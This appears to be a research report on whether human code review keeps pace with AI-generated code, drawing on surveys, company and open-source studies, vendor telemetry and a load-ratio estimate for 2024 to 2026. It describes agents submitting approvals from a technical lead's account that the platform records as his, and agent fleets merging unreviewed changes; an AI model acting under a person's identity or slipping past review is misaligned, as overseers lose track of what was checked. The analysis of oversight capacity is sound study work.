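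Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Independent auditors would question them at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes, about what the work does, what depends on it and how it fails. Those questioned could not use AI to answer, and at least one of them would have to understand each important aspect. Nobody has yet tried the audits.

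### A five-line fix and a 2,000-line change

Suppose a reviewer approves a correct five-line fix ten seconds after the author submits it. At about ten words a line, the fix would take 12 seconds to read at the 250 words a minute that the previous section assumed for prose, so the reviewer could just about have read it. A reviewer who had spent the morning working on the same bug may also understand it completely, while another may have clicked without looking. The correctness of the fix does not show whether the reviewer read it, because someone who approves everything also approves every correct change.

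Counting comments can rank a careless review above a careful one. If a reviewer approves a 2,000-line change after four minutes, they have had time to read about 100 lines, or 5% of it, at 250 words per minute and 10 words per line. Reading all of it would take 80 minutes. The approval could still be sensible if the other 1,900 lines are a library file that the author copied unchanged, or if the reviewer had read an earlier draft. But if the reviewer also wrote "please rename this function", the review would count as substantive, while a careful approval of a five-line fix without comments would not.

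| Meaning of review | Five-line fix, ten seconds | 2,000 lines, four minutes | What a log can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes | Which account approved which version, and when |
| Read-through | Possible | No, unless the reviewer had read it before | Only that the time was too short |
| Substantive review | No | Yes, if the reviewer wrote one comment | Whether there is a comment |
| Understanding | Possible | Very unlikely from this review alone | Nothing direct |

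A short interval between submission and approval can all but rule out a full reading, as with the 2,000 lines, but a long interval does not confirm one because platforms do not record how long anyone looked at the change.

### What is missing from the record

Even the approval can be doubtful. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied his own company, Bashi AI, a small London startup that makes credit-analysis software. He is its technical lead and ran many coding agents through his own GitHub account. Between October 3 and 16, 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main version of its product, not counting automatic updates to outside libraries. Each change had the required approval from an account other than the author's.

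For 71 of the 263, the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted from Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change also showed signs of an agent on the author's side. Manji had decided on some of the approvals himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which. GitHub lists them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

Manji also asked his two engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that they had read and understood every line of the agent-built changes they reviewed. One chose 3 and the other 4. The engineer who chose 3 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." Agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review for this engineer, who checked whether the agents' findings were valid. Manji points out that a person who checks the agents' findings may miss what the agents missed. Two engineers at one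 startup are too few to show how common this is.

Software logs show written comments, but researchers have to work out who wrote them. In their study of one company, He and colleagues first removed the bots, which accounted for about 38% of the review records and half of the comments. They recognized bots by signs such as account names and repetitive text. These signs may be absent when a person posts an AI system's comment under their own name. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 23% of the 996 reviewers who used AI had it post its comments automatically, and 13% posted its comments by hand, unchanged.

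At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight related changes within ten minutes on October 14, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. A program that looks for comments would count these as eight substantive reviews. The engineer may have studied the code beforehand, or agents may have drafted all eight reviews.

Reviewers' understanding can only be measured indirectly. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors track how often and how quickly people review changes and how much they comment. They stress that neither steady nor falling numbers would prove how well reviewers understand the changes.

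### How many hours people review

Review capacity depends first on hours, and the survey by Newman and colleagues is the best source for them. The researchers based its questions on interviews with 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads. Between July 29 and August 21, 2026, they e-mailed the survey to a random sample of 28,130 people who had commented on code at one company within the previous six weeks. They received 2,590 usable responses (9%), and only 6% of those e-mailed finished the survey. The paper does not name the company, but all four authors worked at Microsoft during the study.

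The median respondent estimated that they spend 6 to 10 hours a week on review, which is 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. The sample probably leans toward active reviewers because it excluded anyone who had not written a comment for six weeks, including people who only approve without commenting. The low response rate could bias the result in either direction, since people frustrated with review have more reason to answer and overloaded people have less time to.

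Keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted writing began for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The researchers asked this only of people in one of the survey's two groups who had worked before AI. The first section's figures on thoroughness, with 47% falling short more often and 19% less often, come from a smaller set of between 242 and 317 people. Chance could move a percentage from a sample of that size by about six points, much less than the gap between 47% and 19%, but both figures depend on how well people remember their work of a few years ago.

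Of the respondents, 47% said that missing context in the author's description had become rarer and 20% said it had become more common, perhaps because AI writes the descriptions. They split evenly on poorly tested changes, with 34% saying these had become more common and 34% saying they had become rarer. Their complaints were mainly about quantity. Oversized changes had become more common according to 60% and less common according to 13%, and 42% felt more pressure to review quickly, while 13% felt less.

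Reviewers who used AI did not have an easier time keeping up, by any of the four measures of AI use that Newman and colleagues tested, including how often a person saw AI comments on the changes they reviewed. Only 18% had never used AI for review, so there were few people to compare with. Of the two explanations in the first section, the interviews better support the one in which volume drives reviewers to AI. One developer built a review agent after realizing that reviews could otherwise take eight hours a day.

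The hours people spend on review are not entirely fixed. About a third of those who answered a question on coping strategies had set aside more time for it. But a quarter of the working week is already a large share, and more review leaves less time for other work.

### Where the lines-per-hour guideline comes from

The usual guideline of 200 to 400 lines an hour seems to merge a limit on the size of a review with a limit on its speed. The guideline's best-known source is a study at Cisco in the 2000s. Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear, which sold the review tool used in the study, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that 50 Cisco developers had reviewed 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews over ten months. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the study concluded that 200 lines are a good limit for one review and 400 the absolute maximum, and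 that reviewers should stay below 500 lines an hour.

The figure of 200 to 400 lines originally described the size of a review. Combined with the common advice to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, it implies a speed of about 130 lines an hour (200 lines in 90 minutes) to 400 lines an hour (400 lines in 60 minutes).

The study's totals work out to 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the maximum it recommends. A few very large reviews may account for most of the total, or the 3.2 million lines may be the size of the whole product. The study also counted only the defects that reviewers found. Reviewers who find many problems have to stop and write them up, so slow reviews could look more effective partly because buggy code takes longer to review.

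Older research on formal inspection supports similar or lower speeds. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) used several hundred inspections to relate effort per thousand lines to how well an inspection worked, and to recommend a speed. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gathers several such studies and puts the general rule at 100 to 200 lines an hour. In one, by Basili and Perricone, inspectors found 1.6 errors per 100 lines at 50 lines an hour and only 0.6 at 200. In another, published by Russell in 1991, the speeds ranged more widely:

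| Lines inspected per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Inspectors who went five times as fast found 78% fewer errors in each 100 lines, but about the same number in each hour. If this holds generally, the number of errors a team catches depends mainly on the hours it spends reviewing. A team that tripled its output and reviewed it all in the same number of hours would catch about as many errors as before, in three times as much code. But the inspectors may not have read comparable code at each speed, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

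At one organization studied in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), peer inspection covered a little over 200 lines of code an hour and found 68% of the defects. Developers checking their own code covered over 700 lines an hour and found 14%. The difference in speed may partly explain the gap, but developers also tend to overlook their own mistakes.

Reviewers often go faster than the guideline. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) measured 550 to 685 lines an hour across three rounds of inspection, which it describes as high compared with the recommendations but in line with industry experience. The count included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed inspectors to particular parts of the code. So 400 lines an hour is still a reasonable upper limit for careful review.

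All of these studies predate coding agents, and AI-written code may be slower to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### Reading is faster than understanding

At 250 words a minute and ten words a line, a person could read 1,500 lines an hour. Careful review covers 200 to 400 lines an hour, roughly an eighth to a quarter of that speed. The assumed reading speed is for prose, and code may be slower to read, but even at half the speed a person could read 750 lines an hour. Russell's inspectors found few errors at that pace, so finding errors apparently takes longer than reading the lines.

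People also inspect documents much more slowly than they read them. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that the best inspection speed is about one 300-word page an hour, with a range from 60 to 540 words. That is five words a minute, a fiftieth of normal reading speed for prose. The difficulty of reading code therefore cannot be the only reason code review is slow.

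Reviewers spend the rest of the time on work outside the changed lines. They look up which other parts of the program use a function, think about inputs the author forgot, work out what the change is for, and run the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 practitioners to rank eight review activities by time spent, from 1 for the most to 8 for the least. Running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes, with an average of 4.91, than for human-written ones, with an average of 5.98. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes, at 6.06. The ranks don't measure hours, but they suggest that reviewers rely more on testing when a change is AI-written.

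Bashi AI's engineers similarly said that review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One of them found a test that had passed the automatic checks but failed in three of five runs on a local machine, a problem that reading the diff more closely might never have shown.

A tool that summarizes code or displays it faster therefore speeds up a part of the job that was already fast. AI could still raise review capacity by helping people understand the code, and 79% of the AI-using reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey use it for that. It is unknown whether they understand as much as they would have on their own. In the same survey, 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

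### A weekly budget

Multiplying the hours by the speed gives the amount of code that one person can review in a week:

**Weekly budget** = review hours a week × lines an hour

| Speed | At 6 hours a week | At 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour (careful review, low end) | **1,200 lines** | 2,000 lines |
| 400 lines an hour (careful review, high end) | 2,400 lines | **4,000 lines** |
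| 700 lines an hour (the speed at which developers found 14% of defects) | 4,200 lines | 7,000 lines |
| 1,500 lines an hour (reading without checking) | 9,000 lines | 15,000 lines |

One person can therefore review between 1,200 and 4,000 lines a week. That is roughly 20 to 65 changes of 61 lines, the median size at the company that He and colleagues studied. At their peak, the agents that translated Bun wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so in one to three minutes they could write as much as one person can review in a week.

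The budget also limits how much a team can write before it falls behind on review. If everyone writes and reviews, and each change has one reviewer, the load ratio reaches 1 when the average member submits 1,200 to 4,000 lines a week, or 240 to 800 per working day.

Both ends of the range are probably too high for most teams. Review hours include discussing a change and running it. If reading and thinking about the code take two thirds of the time, the budget falls to between 800 and 2,700 lines. Requiring two reviewers for each change halves the budget, and a second round of review uses more hours without covering new code. But some changes need only a glance. One of Manji's engineers described the effort of re-approving an unchanged diff after a routine update as "close to zero".

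The high figure is more than three times the low one, so a load ratio of 1 by one estimate is above 3 by the other. Changes over time are more reliable if the same hours and speed are used for every year, because an error in either one then changes every year's ratio by the same factor and leaves its percentage growth unchanged.

A more basic objection is that reviewers may no longer aim to read every line. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Lines per hour is a poor measure of that kind of review, because a person can judge a design from a one-page plan. But reviewers also said the volume of changes had partly forced the shift on them. A team that decides to review only designs has changed its stated standard, so its load ratio can no longer be compared with earlier years.

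### Who pays for code its author has not read

Before AI, the effort of writing code limited how much reviewers received. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* reports that developers at one organization wrote about 106 lines an hour during the coding phase, while colleagues inspected a little over 200. A 400-line change therefore took nearly four hours to write and about two to inspect. With an agent, the author might spend ten minutes on instructions for the same 400 lines. The reviewer still needs about two hours, so review is now most of the human work.

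If the author has not read the code, the reviewer also takes over work that the author used to do. Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, call this work "reviewability debt". The reviewer has to find out why a change exists, whether it works and who will look after it, because the author has not said. They distinguish this from correctness, since correct code can be hard to review if nobody explains it. Their respondents wanted AI-written changes to come with a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who answers questions, but did not reject such changes outright.

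Reviewers often cannot get an explanation of a change from its author. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 24% of respondents said that at least half the time an author could not explain or justify a change. 49% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted writing, and 26% said it happened less often. Some interviewees described authors who passed review comments to an agent and sent back whatever it produced, which one called "zero responsibility on the authors". In these cases, the reviewer was in effect instructing the agent through a colleague.

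The burden of review seems to fall unevenly. Interviewees, most of whom had heavy review loads, complained that authors ignored comments and repeated mistakes, but in the broader survey more people said these problems had become rarer than more common. Newman and colleagues suggest that developers who review a lot may run into careless authors more often. The median of 6 to 10 hours does not show such differences, and the people a team relies on most may have the least time left.

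Open-source reviewers are often volunteers who cannot ask a manager for more hours, so they protect their time with rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, but 74% require human involvement and 51% require authors to disclose their use of AI.

Newcomers then bear part of the burden, because reviewers have no track record to judge their work by. A study of 294 projects, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that the merge rate for one-time contributors' changes was about 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would have been without AI. Some of those contributors may have submitted worse code, and others may have done careful work that nobody had time to review.

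In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the remedy developers most often named as helpful was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them. This returns the first reading to the person who ordered the code, but it doesn't create extra hours. An author who reads an agent's 400 lines at the careful speed needs one to two hours, which uses up a good part of the time the agent saved.

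## How output and review have diverged from 2023 to 2026

Two studies have data on both output and human review from the same projects, which is needed to tell whether teams have outgrown their weekly review budget. The study by He and colleagues tracked one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026 in open-source AI projects run by 224 organizations. Vendors of developer tools have published figures from far more companies but explain less about how they calculated them. None of these sources has data from 2023.

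### One company's attempt to double its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The researchers chose the company because conditions there were close to ideal for AI, so they expect a typical company to gain less. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

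Between January and April 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, so the number of active developers grew about 1.5-fold. The number of reviewers also grew 1.5-fold, but changes per reviewer still doubled because each developer was submitting twice as many.

The rise in pull requests doesn't appear to come from developers splitting the same work into smaller ones to meet the public target, which would have given reviewers no more to read. The share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The average developer changed 12,505 lines a month in April 2026, up from 5,246, a 2.4-fold increase that outpaced the growth in pull requests. Output rose mainly when each developer began using AI, with only a small change tied to the date of the target's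 announcement.

Measured lines per developer increased 2.4-fold, and this is the better figure for review load, which depends on total lines. Multiplying the 74% growth in the median pull request by the doubling in the number of pull requests would suggest an increase of about 3.6-fold. That is too high because the average pull request grew by only about 16%, from roughly 247 to 288 lines.

He and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Developers adopted the tools at different times, so this comparison cancels out anything that affected everyone. By this method, AI use had raised a developer's monthly pull requests by a factor of 1.46 by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted,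 put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI therefore explains part of the doubling, though how much is uncertain, and reviewers face the extra changes whatever the cause.

### What happened to the reviews

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive reviews, those with a written human comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

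The number of reviews can rise even when the shares fall, because the total is growing. The table applies the shares to the 3.1-fold growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
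| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

People at the company wrote review comments on 1.7 times as many changes in 2026 as in 2025, but the number of changes that no person other than the author reviewed rose ninefold. Some authors will have read those changes, and AI reviewed at least half of them, since only 16% of all changes lacked an automated review.

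The ninefold figure assumes that the baselines for volume and review share cover the same period. He and colleagues measure volume against January to April 2025, but they do not date the starting review shares of 89% and 39%, and their data go back to January 2024. If 85% of changes had a human review in early 2025, unreviewed changes would have grown 6.6-fold, or more than 12-fold if 92% did. The 1.7-fold rise in substantive reviews is less sensitive to the baseline. The share of merged changes with substantive review peaked at about 48% sometime before the June 2025 announcement, and even from that starting share, the number of substantive reviews would have risen 1.4-fold.

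Substantive reviews grew 1.7-fold from early 2025 while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so substantive reviews per reviewer rose only about 1.1-fold. He and colleagues found much the same for individual reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A few people commented on far more changes, which pushed the average well above the median in some months.

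In the researchers' model of individual developers, the average number of comments on a developer's changes rose after the June 2025 announcement, which is harder to reconcile with thinner review. Comments may have become concentrated on fewer changes, or reviewers may have posted AI-written comments.

Of the outcomes described in the first section, the growing queue came first, and it lasted through 2025. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. That delay shrank in early 2026, mainly because more of the company's changes merged without a substantive review. For changes that did get one, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still about 73 hours in 2026, so careful review had not become faster than it was at the start.

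### Whether quality held

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Pull requests that coworkers later reversed made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. In their model, an individual developer's reversals rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

The researchers also checked whether AI-written changes needed more repairs soon after merging. Within seven days, the author of an AI-labeled change was 5.3 percentage points more likely than the author of another change to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. These authors were more active in general, and the researchers found no significant sign of an increase specific to repairs.

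The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% in early 2025 to 85% in April 2026, which He and colleagues describe as a slight drift. AI-labeled changes merged as often as others by the same author in the same month. But the number of pull requests also grew, so unmerged ones increased about fivefold, from nine of every 100 pull requests in early 2025 to about 47 of the corresponding 310 in April 2026. Some of those will have taken reviewers' time.

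A steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality if approval has become easier to get. Reversals are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and people may notice fewer problems in code they have not read. The study has no data on outages, customer-reported defects or maintainability. It also tracked repairs for only a short time, whereas Xia and Miller, who followed open-source code for up to a year, did find more corrections to agents' lines than to human ones. Pull requests for bug fixes grew 2.6-fold per developer at the company, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones.

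### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories, most of them belonging to AI developers. They used the first quarter of 2024 as their baseline because their detection methods, which look for traces left by agents, matched no pull requests from that period. In the second quarter of 2026, they found traces in 17% of pull requests, a minimum for the share involving agents. To treat old and new changes alike, they counted only reviews, comments and merges within eight weeks of submission. They collected the data to support their proposal for comprehension audits, and falling review figures would strengthen their case.

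The output figures come from 337 regular contributors who submitted at least five pull requests in every quarter studied and averaged at least ten, so they exclude anyone who joined or quit during the period. The median contributor went from 6,260 lines a quarter in early 2024 to 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. Because the sample is small, the true increase is uncertain and is estimated at between 110% and 264%. Contributors with traces of AI use tripled their output. Those without wrote 2.3 times as much as before, perhaps because some of them used AI that left no trace.

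Reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code as the amount of code grew. In early 2024, they wrote 3.96 comments on specific lines for every thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.82 for changes without traces of AI (46% of the early 2024 rate) and 1.44 for changes with them (36%). These rates cover only merged changes that at least one person reviewed, so skipped reviews did not cause the decline.

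The decline may have causes other than reduced attention. Bodkin and colleagues counted every line, including tool-generated code and copied library files, which rarely need comments. AI reviewers may also have raised routine points before a person looked. The researchers call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention.

Review coverage is harder to summarize. The researchers divide pull requests into three groups: those with traces of AI, those without, and those from 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter. They call the last group fleet operators, since such volume suggests automation, though they did not check what these accounts submitted. Adding up the monthly counts for all three groups gives an overall figure that the researchers do not report:

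| Quarter | Merged changes with a human review |
|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | 78% |
| January–March 2026 | 73% |
| April–June 2026 | 69% |

The latest figure is close to the 68% at the company that He and colleagues studied, but it was reached in a different way. People reviewed 77% to 82% of changes without traces of AI throughout the period. The overall rate fell largely because fleet operators' share of merged changes rose from 5% to 15%, while the share of their changes that people reviewed fell from 49% in the second quarter of 2024 to 22% in the second quarter of 2026. Fleet operators accounted for about 38% of the merged changes that nobody reviewed in that latest quarter.

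The fall comes from newer and growing projects. For the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the same calculation gives 76% in early 2024 and 78% in the second quarter of 2026, so established open-source projects reviewed as large a share of their changes as before. But their reviewers wrote far fewer comments per line. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 52% of its early-2024 level for changes without traces of AI and to 36% for changes with them.

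### More code, about as many comments

Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a rough idea of how much commenting each contributor's code receives:

**Comments per contributor** = thousands of lines per contributor × comments per thousand lines

Multiplying output by the number of comments per unit of output gives about 25 comments a quarter in early 2024 (6.26 × 3.96) and between 25 (17.72 × 1.44) and 32 (17.72 × 1.82) in the second quarter of 2026. Output rose 2.8-fold, but the number of comments stayed about the same or rose by up to 30%.

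The calculation mixes two kinds of average. The output figure is for the median contributor, while the comment rate pools all lines and all comments, so large projects and prolific authors dominate it. In a hypothetical group, three people write 2,000, 6,000 and 40,000 lines. If the first two triple their output and the third's stays the same, the median triples from 6,000 to 18,000, but the total rises by only a third. The pooled comment rate applies to the total, so combining it with the median can give a result that doesn't describe anyone.

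Using pooled figures throughout avoids this problem. Based on the monthly rates and line counts that Bodkin and colleagues publish, people wrote about 54,000 comments on ordinary accounts' changes in the first quarter of 2024 and about 108,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The lines in those changes rose 4.4-fold, from 13.6 to 59.2 million. The number of active authors with an official role in a project (insiders) rose 2.5-fold, from 1,432 to 3,526, so comments per insider fell from 38 to 31. Insiders who write code are only a stand-in for reviewers, whom the study does not count, and outsiders also submit and review code.

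Comments per person therefore fell by about a fifth on one calculation and rose by up to 30% on the other. Neither result is precise, but both are far below the growth in code. This is consistent with the steady three commented reviews a month at the company that He and colleagues studied. It is also consistent with older inspection studies, in which the number of errors people found depended more on the hours they spent than on how many lines they covered.

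### What the vendors report

Companies that sell tools for managing software teams can use telemetry, the data their products collect automatically from customers. These companies can study far more teams than academic researchers can, but they have a commercial interest in the results.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Faros reports that pull requests merged per developer rose by 16.2% and bugs per developer by 54%. Pull requests also became 51% larger, according to *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), Faros' summary of the same report. If the increases in the number and size of pull requests apply to the same developers, each merged about 1.75 times as many lines as before.

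These percentages compare low with high AI adoption, so they do not measure change from year to year. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, and a team can reach high adoption in any month. The 98% in the company's 2025 report describes teams and the 16.2% describes developers, so the lower figure does not show that AI's effect fell sharply within a year. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, the 2025 report also found that pull requests were 154% larger.

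Median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the median wait for a first review by 156.6%, according to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* He et al. found a smaller slowdown at their own company, where the slowest tenth of changes with a substantive review took less than twice as long at the peak as before. The two results are not directly comparable, because Faros' figures are medians across many companies and He et al.'s company also relieved its queue by skipping human review. Time in review includes waiting, so the 441.5% increase does not mean that people read for five times as long.

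LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams in 42 countries. LinearB found that AI pull requests waited 4.6 times as long for review as others, but reviewers then finished them in half the time. Teams accepted 32.7% of the AI pull requests and 84.4% of the manual ones.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI-labeled change waited only about 15% longer for its first human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The contrast with LinearB's results shows how much these controls matter. The low acceptance rate of LinearB's AI pull requests suggests that many were unsolicited changes by agents, which reviewers may leave until last, whoever launched the agent. The faster reviews could reflect quick rejections or less careful reading.

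Secondary pages often garble these numbers:

- Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that the defect rate per developer went "from 9% to 54%". Faros reported a 9% increase in bugs in 2025 and a 54% increase in 2026, so the two numbers are separate increases, and neither is a rate.
- code-board, in *Code Review Is Now the Bottleneck*, credits the 4.6-fold wait to Opsera, another vendor, while LinearB publishes it as a finding of its own.
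- baeseokjae, in *LinearB 2026 Engineering Benchmarks*, gives the wait as 5.3 times for changes by agents, and turns LinearB's 4,800 teams into 4,800 organizations. The 5.3 may describe a narrower group of changes than the 4.6.

Faros also reports that 31% more pull requests merge without any review. This is an increase from an unstated starting level, not the share of pull requests merged without review. For example, if 10% had merged without review before, about 13% would now, assuming the total number of pull requests stayed the same.

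### The record by year

The table sets out what the sources measured in each year. A dash means that none of them measured it.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output:** merged lines per engineer (2024 = 1) | About 1 | 1 | – | 8 (April–June) | Anthropic |
| **Output:** pull requests per developer a month | – | – | 21 (January–April) | 44 (April) | He and colleagues |
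| **Output:** lines per regular contributor a quarter | – | 6,260 (January–March) | – | 17,720 (April–June) | Bodkin and colleagues |
| **Reviewers:** size of the pool (early 2025 = 1) | – | – | 1 | 1.5 (April) | He and colleagues |
| **Reviewers:** active insiders, as a stand-in | – | 1,432 (January–March) | 3,002 (October–December) | 3,526 (April–June) | Bodkin and colleagues |
| **Coverage:** changes with a human review, one company | – | – | 89% (date assumed) | 68% (April) | He and colleagues |
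| **Coverage:** changes with a human review, open source | – | 76% (January–March) | 78% (October–December) | 69% (April–June) | Worked out from Bodkin and colleagues |
| **Depth:** changes with a written human comment | – | – | 39% (date assumed) | 21% (April) | He and colleagues |
| **Depth:** human comments per thousand lines | – | 4.0 (January–March) | 2.7 (October–December) | 1.8 (April–June) | Worked out from Bodkin and colleagues |

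Only Anthropic's series goes back to 2023, and it covers only output, so the other measures use early 2024 in place of 2023. The main coding agents had not yet been released by then, and Anthropic's output per engineer had been flat since 2021, so review at the start of 2024 probably resembled review in 2023. However, programmers were already using chatbots and code completion in both years. If those tools raised output between 2023 and early 2024, the table understates the growth since 2023.

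In open source, reviews became less detailed before they became less common. By late 2025, reviewers were writing a third fewer comments per line than in early 2024, but they still reviewed 78% of merged changes. Only about 3% of submissions showed traces of agents by then, so agents cannot be the whole reason for the drop in comments per line. The share of merged changes that were reviewed fell in 2026, when traces of AI became common and operators of agent fleets multiplied their output.

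Both studies end before the summer of 2026. GitHub says the share of pull requests that agents started more than doubled between March and September, but nobody has published comparable review figures for those months.

### How far the load ratio rose

The growth in the load ratio can be written as:

**Growth in the load ratio** = growth in lines submitted ÷ growth in (reviewers × hours each × lines an hour)

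No source measured review hours or careful reading speed over the whole period, so the simplest assumption is that neither changed. The ratio then grows at the same rate as code per reviewer. Where a study does not count reviewers, the table uses code per author, which assumes that the numbers of authors and reviewers grew at the same rate, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied. The median reviewer in Newman and colleagues' survey reported 6 to 10 hours a week, and the last column shows what that would become if the time needed grew with the code.

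| Evidence | Period | Growth in load per person | A 6-to-10-hour week becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faros: pull requests × size | Low to high AI adoption | 1.8 times | 11–18 hours |
| He and colleagues: pull requests | Early 2025 to April 2026 | 2 times | 12–20 hours |
| He and colleagues: lines | Early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.4 times | 14–24 hours |
| Bodkin and colleagues: lines | Early 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.8 times | 17–28 hours |
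| Anthropic: merged lines | 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times | 48–80 hours |

For teams outside the AI companies, the best estimate is that the ratio rose two- to threefold between early 2024 and mid-2026. This estimate is based on one enthusiastic company, prominent AI projects and a vendor's customers, so the ratio may have risen less for an average software team. Anthropic's eightfold increase is far above this range and is the only figure here from a company that builds the models.

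More time spent on review or faster reviewing would lower these estimates. If reviewers spent a quarter more time on review and AI helped them work a quarter faster with the same care, a 2.4-fold rise would shrink to about 1.5-fold. There is some evidence that review time has grown, since about a third of respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey had set aside more time for it. But developers at the company that He and colleagues studied were active on only about one more day a month, so any large increase in review time would have had to replace other work. Rahman and colleagues also cite evidence that AI-written code goes through about 12% more rounds of review, which would raise the ratio.

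The load ratio's level is less certain than its growth. In early 2025, a developer at He and colleagues' company changed about 1,210 lines a week. If every developer reviews as much code as they write, and each change has one reviewer, the weekly review budget of 1,200 to 4,000 lines gives a load ratio between 0.3 and 1.0. By April 2026, the same developer changed about 2,890 lines a week, which gives a ratio between 0.7 and 2.4.

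At the low end, the company could still have reviewed everything carefully in 2026. At the high end, its reviewers were already at their limit in early 2025 and a year later had well over twice as much work as they could handle. The growing queue in 2025 and the later fall in human review fit the high end better. However, the figures for hours come from another company, and the line counts include deleted and machine-generated lines, which reviewers can often skim.

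With eight times the lines to review, no plausible change in hours would close the gap, since even the low estimate of 48 hours is more than a full working week. To review every line in their old hours, engineers would have to cover 1,600 to 3,200 lines an hour, which is faster than people read without checking anything. At their old speed and hours, they would review one line in eight. The figure of 6 to 10 hours comes from a different company in the summer of 2026, after AI had already raised the load, so an engineer at Anthropic may have started from fewer. Someone who spent only 3 hours a week on review in 2024 would still need 24.

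## Whether the gap means that people are losing oversight

The load ratio probably rose two- to threefold at ordinary software teams between early 2024 and mid-2026, and more at Anthropic. Figures like these often lead people to conclude that humans are losing oversight of what AI systems produce. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Output grows faster than the hours people have for review.
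2. The time a person needs to review each change does not fall enough to compensate.
3. Some of what people leave unreviewed matters.
4. Nothing else does the work of human review.

If all four hold, human oversight shrinks. But each can be only partly true, and several small weaknesses can together undo that conclusion. Suppose output per reviewer triples, but each change takes a third less time to review and reviewers can safely skip half of all changes. Each reviewer's workload then stays the same, since 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

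### Whether output has to outgrow review hours

Output grew faster than review between 2024 and 2026, but teams don't have to accept more code than they can check. The company that He and colleagues studied doubled its pull requests per developer after its chief technology officer set that as a target.

Teams could also turn writing time into review time. Anthropic expects that once AI-written code is as good as engineers' own, engineers will stop writing code and only review it. Someone who now reviews for 6 to 10 hours of a 40-hour week could review four to nearly seven times as much by spending the whole week on it. That would cover a threefold rise in review load, but not the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code.

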